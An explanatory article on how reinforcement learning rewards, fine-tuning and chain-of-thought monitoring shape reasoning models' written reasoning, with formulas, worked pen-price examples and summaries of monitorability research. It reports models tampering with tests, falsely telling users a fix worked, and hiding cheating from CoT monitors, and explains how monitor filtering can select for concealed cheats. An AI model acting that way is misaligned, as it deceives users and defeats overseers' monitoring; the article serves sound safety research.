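# How Training Objectives and Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Affect the Quality of Model Reasoning

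## Written reasoning, monitors and what counts as good reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or takes an action. If a shop sells three pens for £2 and a user asks what twelve pens cost, the CoT might read: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2. Four times two is eight." The model then gives the answer, £8, as separate text. On a hard mathematics problem or a long programming job, the CoT can fill many pages, and some companies show users only a summary of it.

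Developers build such a model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of good responses and adjust the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of imitating examples. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the pen problem, the scoring procedure could compare only the final answer with an answer key. The CoT itself would then not be scored, and it would change mainly because some ways of writing it lead to right answers more often than others.

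A reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can sometimes earn it in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can tamper with the tests instead of writing a correct program. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models programming tasks that no legitimate program could complete, some of them with impossible time limits, so any model whose tests passed must have subverted them. In one CoT, the model considered interfering with the program's clock and wrote that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". (Monkey patching is replacing part of a program while it runs.) In another sample, the model hacked the tests without any sign of the decision in its CoT and told the user that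 the fix was in place.

A monitor is a person or model that reads the CoT, the actions or both to detect errors or misbehaviour. Language models now commonly do this job, and their verdicts can block an agent's action before it does harm, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A monitor could find evidence in the CoT about the clock, but for the other sample it would have to rely on the code.

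Developers choose what earns reward and who reads the CoT, and these two choices are easy to confuse. Monitoring is read-only if its verdicts don't affect the reward or the selection of training data, and read-only monitoring doesn't change the model that wrote the CoT. Once a bad verdict lowers the reward, the monitor is part of the training. So if a model's reasoning gets better or worse over time, the cause could be the rewards, the fact that someone reads the steps, or a link between the two that the developer may not have intended. Telling these causes apart requires some care about what "better" means.

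### Four qualities that come apart

Suppose the model had answered the pen question with "Twelve pens make six pairs. Six plus two is eight." The answer key would still accept £8, but the steps are nonsense. This example is invented, but models can reach correct answers through incorrect steps. Guan and colleagues point out that a model can also apply the right theorem and then get the answer wrong because of a multiplication error.

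Faithfulness is the degree to which the CoT reflects what produced the answer, and it is separate from whether the steps are correct. The nonsense about pairs might be faithful, if that is how the model got to eight. Correct arithmetic can be unfaithful if the model copied "£8" from a stray file and wrote the steps to fit. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor has indicated answer D. When the model's answer changes to D, they check whether the CoT shows the hint's influence. They also alter the CoT and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the answer may not depend on the written steps.

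Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They count a step as faithful only if the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) encode the step's content and that encoding helps to cause the output. This standard is hard to meet. They tested DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, on questions about security flaws in code. They could tell from the activations which kinds of step the CoT contained, but a classifier that saw only the text did about as well. An intervention gave better evidence. When they suppressed the internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed directions chosen at random. This suggests some causal link between the written step and the answer, but it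 falls well short of showing that the whole CoT is faithful.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the chain of thought. Bad reasoning can be very legible, and a model can reason well in a shorthand that nobody else can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to grade both legibility and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader needs.

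Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour from the CoT, such as whether the model has tampered with a test. It depends on the monitor as well as the CoT. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model with a faithful CoT in French, which is unmonitorable for a monitor that does not understand French, even if the CoT contains all the information the monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) identifies three ways monitoring can fail. The CoT may omit the relevant information, it may present the information in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or it may state everything clearly and the monitor may still predict wrongly.

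Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a monitor does not need a completely faithful CoT. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its CoT then omits part of the computation, but any monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. They add that full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure in practice, so OpenAI cares about it only to the extent that it affects monitorability.

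The argument is persuasive for deciding what to measure, but it does not justify inferring one quality from another, as results from Li and colleagues show. They had a jury of three OpenAI models grade analyses using the code, the CoT, the final answer and the reference answer. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across the outputs of three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect.

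One of the analyses the monitor passed unanimously contained the claim that null characters buried in a text would make a C program reserve too little memory and overflow. In C, a null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy the text both stop there, so there was no overflow. The claim was explicit in a legible CoT, but the monitor could not tell that it was false. The sample is small, and two human graders agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

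Their other experiment had the opposite result. A monitor correctly distinguished answers that an authority's hint had changed from those it had not. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the CoT helped, let alone that it was faithful.

### Scoring a monitor

To say that monitorability has risen or fallen, researchers need a number. Much of the recent work uses g-mean², which Guan and colleagues adapted from an existing statistic. It multiplies two rates:

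g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it clears. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 CoTs in which the model cheated and clears 90 of 100 in which it did not, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A monitor that flags everything catches every cheat but clears no honest run. Its true positive rate is 1 and its true negative rate is 0, so the product of the two is 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, because its true positive rate is 0. One that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes 0.25 the baseline for a monitor with no information.

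More familiar measures fail here because the rate of misbehavior varies between models and during training. A monitor that flags everything is 99% accurate if 99 of 100 runs are cheats. The F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that are right, has a related problem. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest runs has an F1 of about 0.84 on 100 cheats and 100 honest runs. With 10,000 honest runs instead, it raises 1,000 false alarms and its F1 drops to about 0.14, although neither the monitor nor the text is worse. The g-mean² is 0.72 in both cases.

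False alarms also matter in real results. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared implicit and explicit nudges to a model, and asked a monitor whether the nudge had shifted the model's behaviour. In one setting, the detection rate was 11 percentage points higher with the explicit nudge, but the g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because the monitor also raised more false alarms.

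Scoring a monitor requires knowing which cases are bad. This is easy for an impossible programming task, because if the tests pass, the model must have hacked them. Hints are harder, since a model given a hint toward answer D might have chosen D anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore run each question with and without the hint and compare. In their illustration, a model picks D 25% of the time by guessing without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the D answers, and a monitor that flags at least that share of them gets full marks for detection. This threshold is lenient, since the hint actually accounts for 94% of the D answers in the illustration, but an experimenter who sees only the two percentages cannot know that.

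Another kind of test measures whether the monitor can find a valid method behind a correct answer. One problem gives the distance a muon, a short-lived particle, travels before it decays, together with its average lifetime, and asks for its speed. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives a speed faster than light, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly used relativity, and the monitor looks for that in the CoT. Wrong answers can't serve as negative cases because they may come from the multiplication slips mentioned above, so Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1. The score therefore doesn't penalize a monitor that reports a valid method in every CoT, and they checked for that separately with handmade counterexamples. Although scores from the different kinds of test have the same name, they are not strictly the same quantity.

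### Useful but fragile

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint position paper on whether CoT monitoring would last. The paper called CoT monitoring a new and fragile opportunity and recommended investing in it to supplement other safety methods, not replace them.

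They gave two reasons to expect a CoT to be informative. One is that models have to put some of their reasoning into text when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The architecture does not force that text to mean what it appears to mean, but pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in the ordinary way.

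The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In several experiments, models that exploited a faulty reward or sabotaged a task wrote things like "Let's hack" in the CoT. Propensity is the weaker of the two reasons. Guan and colleagues later found truly unmonitorable samples in tasks where a model's tools had failed and it could misbehave just by falsely reporting that the work was done, a lie simple enough to tell without working it out first.

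Korbak and colleagues worried about four developments, three of which are choices about training. First, scaling up reinforcement learning on final answers weakens the influence of human-written text, and in earlier experiments models had drifted away from readable English under such rewards. Second, developers might reward the CoT itself for being short, valid, inoffensive or in a certain style, which could make it a less faithful guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Third, training the answer to satisfy a grader may indirectly change the CoT, because the same network writes both. The fourth development is new architectures that reason in internal numbers and may not need to write anything.

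Monitoring may also make CoTs less revealing, in two ways. A developer who uses a CoT monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks over many training runs may end up favouring models whose CoTs reveal less, even though no reward depended on the CoT text. A model that learns from training or from its instructions that someone reads its CoT might also hide its reasoning. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues raised both as possibilities that still needed testing.

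They advised developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results when releasing a model, and use the scores in decisions, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if training has made its CoT harder to monitor. They thought a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning steps if this made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves the same option open.

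There is now more evidence that CoT monitorability is fragile. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded from two indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more capable. A month later, Taylor and colleagues reported from pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

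## How a training signal reaches the reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, then draws one. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities. A training signal can therefore affect the CoT only by changing the weights, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

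A reasoning model draws its text in two stages. Given a question q, it samples a CoT c, and then it samples an output o with both q and c in front of it:

c ~ π(c | q), then o ~ π(o | c, q)

Here π stands for the model's probabilities, following the notation in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026). The probability of a CoT is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

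Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, written θ, to raise the average reward:

J(θ) = E[ r_out(q, o) + λ · r_cot(c) ]

E is the average over questions and the model's sampled responses. The output reward r_out depends only on the question and the output. The CoT reward r_cot depends on the text of the reasoning, and λ sets its weight. When λ = 0 and r_out is a correctness check, this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the main method for training reasoning models. For a mathematics problem, a short program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", in the words of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

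### From the reward to each token

Write R for the total reward. For a single question, the average reward is a sum over every response the model could give:

J(θ) = Σ π(c, o | q) · R

The reward for a given response does not depend on the weights, but its probability does. The gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest, is therefore

∇J = Σ ∇π(c, o | q) · R

Nobody can add up all possible texts. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average, which a developer can estimate from samples:

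∇J = E[ R · ∇log π(c, o | q) ]

The logarithm then splits into separate terms for the tokens:

∇J = E[ (r_out + λ · r_cot) · (Σ ∇log π(CoT token) + Σ ∇log π(output token)) ]

Each ∇log π term is the change in the weights that would make its token more likely at that position. A positive multiplier makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The output reward multiplies the terms for both CoT and output tokens, regardless of each token's content, even though the grader never read the CoT.

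A CoT reward, by contrast, affects the output only indirectly. The CoT is complete before the model starts its output, so r_cot is a fixed number by then. Multiplying the output terms by a fixed number adds nothing on average, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to 1 and an increase for one must be offset by decreases for others. The reward affects the output only because training changes the CoT that comes before the output, and because the model uses the same weights to write both.

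### Four answers to the pen question

Using raw rewards makes gradient estimates noisy, so developers usually subtract a baseline from the rewards, which reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular way to do this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the baseline is the group's average reward. Each response's difference from that average is its advantage. Yan and Hewitt use this simple form, with eight responses per question.

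Suppose a model answers the question from the previous section, about the price of twelve pens at three for £2, four times:

| CoT | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2. Four times two is eight. | £8 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Twelve pens make six pairs. Six plus two is eight. | £8 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2. Four times two is six. | £6 | 0 | −0.5 |
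| Twelve pens at £2 each cost twenty-four. | £24 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average reward is 0.5. Every token of the nonsense about pairs gets a multiplier of +0.5, the same as every token of the correct solution.

The response that ends in £6 used the right method but got the final multiplication wrong. It matches the correct solution word for word up to "Four times two is", so this shared text gets +0.5 once and −0.5 once, and the two cancel. The update then makes "eight" more likely and "six" less likely at the point where the mistake occurred. Comparing a right response with a wrong one can thus locate an error that no grader pointed out. But no failed response in this group mentions pairs, so nothing cancels the update that makes them more likely. After "Twelve pens make", "six pairs" becomes more likely and "four groups" less likely.

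More samples would usually correct this. Suppose half of the model's responses begin with groups and 90% of those are right, while the other half begin with pairs and only 30% are right. The average reward is then 0.6, so the groups opening has an average advantage of +0.3 and the pairs opening −0.3. As Lambert puts it, training raises the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. If the answer, £8, is already available to the model, however, it may give that answer equally often whichever opening it writes. Both openings then have an average advantage of zero, and training does not favour the sound one, because an output reward removes bad reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning leads to fewer correct answers.

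The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. Lambert points out that this division gives more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one response in four were correct, its advantage would rise from 0.75 to about 1.73, but would still be the same for every token in that response.

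Clipping is an exception to this equal treatment. Developers often make several updates from one batch of responses. They clip these updates to keep the model from changing too abruptly, so a token whose probability has already moved past a set limit gets no further push. According to Lambert, this can cut off rare but important reasoning steps. Yan and Hewitt avoid the problem by sampling fresh responses for each update.

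Many training runs add other terms. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This keeps the wording of the CoT closer to where it started, though Lambert notes that many reasoning projects now switch the penalty off. A process reward scores each step. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so the false step about pairs could count against a response with the right answer.

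### What a monitor adds to the gradient

If a monitor reads all four CoTs and flags the one about pairs, but λ = 0, the advantages remain +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the update is the same as it would be without a monitor. Read-only monitoring adds no term to the gradient, no matter how many CoTs the monitor reads or how severely it judges them. The CoT can still change during training, but the monitor does not cause that change. The output reward applies to all of the CoT's tokens, which is one way that rewards on the answer spill over into the reasoning.

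Suppose instead that the developer sets r_cot to −1 for a flagged CoT and λ to 0.5. The total rewards are now 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.375, so the advantage of the response about pairs falls from +0.5 to +0.125. With λ = 1 it falls to −0.25, and training makes the response less likely despite its correct answer. The reasoning may then improve or merely look better, depending on whether text that the monitor doesn't flag can also describe the work behind a high-scoring answer.

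A small λ may still be harmful. Developers may also reward the CoT without knowing it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened in some training runs, where graders saw the CoT. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* suggests a rule of thumb: if the spread in rewards due to the CoT is one ten-thousandth of the total spread, training on N responses should change the CoT about as much as training on N/10,000 responses in which the CoT determined the whole reward. Training on ten million responses would then have about the same effect on the CoT as training on a thousand responses rewarded only for their CoT.

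The rule follows from the plain policy gradient with small updates, and the reviewer, who works at an AI safety organisation, knew of no strong evidence against it. It is still an extrapolation, mainly useful as a warning that a faint signal can add up over a large training run.

### Selection that works like a reward

A monitor can influence training even if no reward formula mentions it. Suppose a developer samples responses from a model, discards those that the monitor flags, and fine-tunes the same model on the rest. Let k be 1 for a response that the developer keeps and 0 for one that the developer discards. Apart from a constant factor, the first fine-tuning update follows

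E[ k · ∇log π(c, o | q) ]

This is the policy gradient with k in place of R. If k depends on what the monitor found in the CoT, the filter is a CoT reward.

The equivalence is already known for filters that keep only correct answers. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses as an approximation to policy-gradient updates. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of +1. The same algebra applies when the filter checks for something other than correctness.

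The match is imperfect for two reasons. A discarded response gets a multiplier of zero instead of a negative multiplier, so it becomes less likely only because the kept responses become more likely. Also, once the weights have changed, the stored responses no longer represent what the model would write. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct responses from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct responses that the model produced as it learned. Early in training the two methods did about equally well, but later the second did clearly better.

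Filtering can damage monitorability, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 100 programming runs that pass their tests, 40 are honest, 40 cheat and say so in the CoT, and 20 cheat without saying so. A monitor flags the 40 open cheats and the developer removes them, leaving 40 honest runs and 20 silent cheats. If fine-tuning reproduces this mixture, the rate of cheating falls from 60% to 33%, but the share of cheats revealed in the CoT falls from two thirds to none. This can happen even though the developer never asked for concealment, because the filter removes only the cheats that the monitor catches.

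Monitoring can also affect the reasoning, less obviously, when developers use it to choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) to keep, even though that choice involves no reward or training data. Suppose two checkpoints each cheat in 10% of runs, but one reveals 90% of its cheats in the CoT and the other reveals 20%. The monitor flags 9% of runs from the first and 2% from the second, so a developer who prefers fewer flags keeps the second, even though it cheats just as often.

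A monitorability score would lead to the opposite choice, because it compares the monitor's verdicts with known cases of cheating. Korbak and colleagues' advice to return to an earlier checkpoint when monitorability drops therefore does not create the same incentive. Any single choice also exerts only weak pressure, since picking one of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits of information, while reinforcement learning can draw on millions of scored responses. The pressure can accumulate, though, if a developer makes such choices for model after model, or repeatedly uses a monitor to decide which training tasks to repair.

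### Copying reasoning and changing expectations

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text is the most direct way to shape a CoT. The developer supplies a question x and a complete response y, and training minimises

L(θ) = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets it out. When y includes a CoT, the loss has a term for each of its tokens, and the standard version weights them all equally. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCORE*, criticise this because some tokens contribute much more to the reasoning than others. If a demonstration contained the line about pairs, the model would learn to copy it as diligently as a valid step.

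Training on demonstrations differs from reinforcement learning mainly in where the text comes from. Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for text it happens to write, so it has few chances to reinforce a phrase that the model uses once in a thousand responses. Developers can include that phrase in demonstrations as often as they like, which is why a small dataset can have visible effects.

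METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned four reasoning models on only 240 examples of CoTs that followed instructions about the CoT itself. This raised average CoT controllability, a model's ability to change features of its CoT on instruction while still doing the task, from 2.9% to 8.8% on a different set of tests. Controllability rose most for instructions to write in a specified case, avoid certain words or add given sentences. The final level is low, but METR took the result as evidence that developers could raise controllability by accident.

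Demonstrations can also pass reasoning habits from one model to the next. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model may inherit a CoT that is hard to monitor even if its reasoning was never graded during its own reinforcement learning.

A model trained on documents learns to predict the text of articles, reports or stories, as in pretraining. These need not contain any question or CoT, and the loss has no term for the reasoning. But the same weights produce the model's next CoT from the first token, so the model may begin a task with different expectations. For instance, a developer could train a model on thousands of articles about a grader that checks only final answers. The articles would not show the model what to write in its CoT, but they could change what it expects will earn a reward before it starts writing. *Measuring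 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, Contrastive SDF (synthetic document fine-tuning), to study whether models pursue reward.

A developer who trains a model on demonstrations knows which words it is learning to write, but not whether those words will describe the computation behind its answers. Training on documents leaves the wording of the CoT open, so the model has no script to recite, but the effect on its reasoning is harder to predict from the training text.

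| Signal | What it grades | Which tokens it changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reward | The final answer or action | All CoT and output tokens | Whether the steps are sound or faithful |
| CoT reward | The text of the CoT | CoT tokens directly, output tokens indirectly | Computation that the text leaves out |
| Process reward | Each written step | Tokens in that step and earlier ones | Whether the answer depended on the step |
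| KL penalty | Distance from a reference model | All CoT and output tokens | Whether a change is an improvement |
| Filtering by a monitor's verdict | Whole responses, to keep or discard | All tokens in the kept responses | Misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag |
| Checkpoint choice by number of flags | Whole models | None by gradient; the choice replaces all the weights at once | Whether few flags mean good behaviour or concealment |
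| Fine-tuning on reasoning text | Nothing; every example counts as correct | All tokens in the examples, including the CoT | Whether the copied steps match the model's own computation |
| Training on documents | Nothing; every document counts as correct | Document tokens directly, CoT tokens through shared weights | What the model goes on to write in its CoT |
| Read-only monitoring | The CoT, the actions or both | None | Behaviour that leaves no trace in what the monitor reads |

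## Rewards for correct final answers

RLVR needs problems with checkable answers and a model that already solves some of them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical small run, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, on about 7,500 competition mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of about a thousand problems. After 140 steps, or roughly 20 passes through the problems, GRPO had raised the share of held-out problems the model solved on a single attempt from 64.5% to 77.5%.

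Every reward in that run depended only on whether the final answer matched an answer key, so the higher score does not show whether the reasoning became sounder, whether the answers came to depend more on the reasoning, or whether a monitor would learn more from reading it.

### Whether right answers teach right steps

In the pen example, an answer reward favoured the sound opening because it led to the right answer more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this pattern into a theorem. Let p be the share of CoTs that are correct, α the chance that a correct CoT leads to the right answer, and β the chance that an incorrect one does. The average reward is then

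μ = pα + (1 − p)β

With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group of responses are

correct CoT: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect CoT: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is larger than β, training makes correct CoTs more likely and incorrect ones less likely, even though the grader doesn't read the CoTs. In the pen example, p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, so the advantages are about +0.61 for correct CoTs and −0.61 for incorrect ones.

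The theorem assumes that α is larger than β, a condition Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They acknowledge that this condition can fail, for instance when pretraining has left the model with a false belief that happens to produce right answers. The theorem also covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee that better reasoning carries over to new ones.

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but an incorrect CoT that reaches the right answer still earns the full reward. Among flawed CoTs, training therefore favours those that most reliably end in the right answer, which pushes β up and narrows the gap that drives the improvement. Their training run on Qwen2.5-32B is consistent with this worry. Among responses with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training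 questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### The sharpening dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave a less flattering account of RLVR. They compared trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before reinforcement learning, using pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then

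pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 15.5%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The model now solves A more reliably but can no longer solve B, a change researchers call sharpening.

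Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models solved more when k was large. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it might well have written them itself. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but fine-tuning on the reasoning of a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

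Wen and colleagues objected that a base model given hundreds of attempts may simply guess the right answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge model approves the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

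The value of this result depends on the judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested judges by introducing controlled errors into 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 92% of solutions with one number changed in the middle of the reasoning, compared with 90% of the intact ones. It still accepted 71% when only the final answer was changed. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong answers but missed the altered numbers just as often. One of them, Qwen3.6, accepted 34% of solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but 54% when the same wrong number also ran through the reasoning, so agreement between the steps and the answer influenced its verdicts more than correct mathematics did.

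A single altered number is a mild error, and Wen and colleagues did check some of the hardest cases by hand, finding that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. But Yue and colleagues had also checked CoTs by hand and got a different result. On grade-school problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one correct CoT for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they make it hard to dismiss the base model's rare successes as guesses. Guessing is an even weaker explanation for the programming results, because a guessed program seldom passes a full set of tests.

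Several papers from 2026 examine when sharpening happens. Chen and colleagues point out that one success in eight attempts, as in the run described at the start of this section, suggests a success rate of around one eighth, and at that rate pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem cannot improve its pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model writes. They call this overtraining. On two difficult benchmarks, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

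They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the average did not show the gain. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This is good evidence that a falling average does not rule out new abilities. But the abilities may not have been new, because a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

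*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a related explanation for the losses. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it samples a rare correct one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) instead attributes the losses to earlier fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions. In its experiments, applying reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Earlier fine-tuning cannot fully explain the losses, however, since Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics runs from base models without fine-tuning, and 32 attempts may be too few to expose the losses they found.

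For anyone reading the CoT, though, the typical attempt matters more than the best of 256, and sharpening can improve the typical attempt. If a base model uses a sound method once in fifty attempts and training makes that method the usual one, the model has learned no new method, but its typical CoT is much better. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found this kind of selection at the level of single tokens. RLVR mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model, and rarely promoted very unlikely ones.

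*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) examined the reasoning steps in models' solutions to probability problems. In 7-billion-parameter models, RLVR generally reduced derivation, copying and arithmetic errors more than fine-tuning on worked reasoning did. A language model graded the steps, so the doubts about judges apply here too. Still, RLVR most likely makes steps more correct on average when the answer is hard to reach without correct steps, but does not eliminate many kinds of flawed reasoning that lead to right answers.

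Yue and colleagues tested open models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether a model trained for much longer could surpass its base model, so their results do not establish how far sharpening limits RLVR.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

A CoT can be correct without affecting the model's final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) develops two measures to detect this.

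Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model needs its CoT. The researchers cut the CoT off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the answer it originally chose. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full CoT, and average the differences:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they differ more. In the pen problem, a model that works out the price should give £8 a low probability after "Twelve pens make" and a high one after "Four times two is eight". A model that copied £8 from a stray file would give it a high probability throughout, so its CIR would be close to zero.

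Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether someone else could get the answer from the CoT. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the CoT with the answer deleted and follows the reasoning to its conclusion, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. For example, "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2. Four times two is" should pass because the text includes everything needed to reach the answer, while a vague plan to "divide the pens into groups and multiply" should fail.

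Neither measure checks whether the steps are true. "Six plus two is" also leads a reader who hasn't seen the question to eight, so the nonsense about pairs could score 1 on SR. Its CIR could also be high if the model relied on it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can generate and grade. RLVR raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, so cutting the CoT short hardly changed the answer. Tasks with higher initial scores tended to have higher final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

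The CoT sometimes lost almost all of its reasoning during training. On a matrix puzzle, accuracy improved while the CoT shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. By the end of training on a number puzzle, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote only "reasoning process here" as its CoT, a placeholder copied from its instructions.

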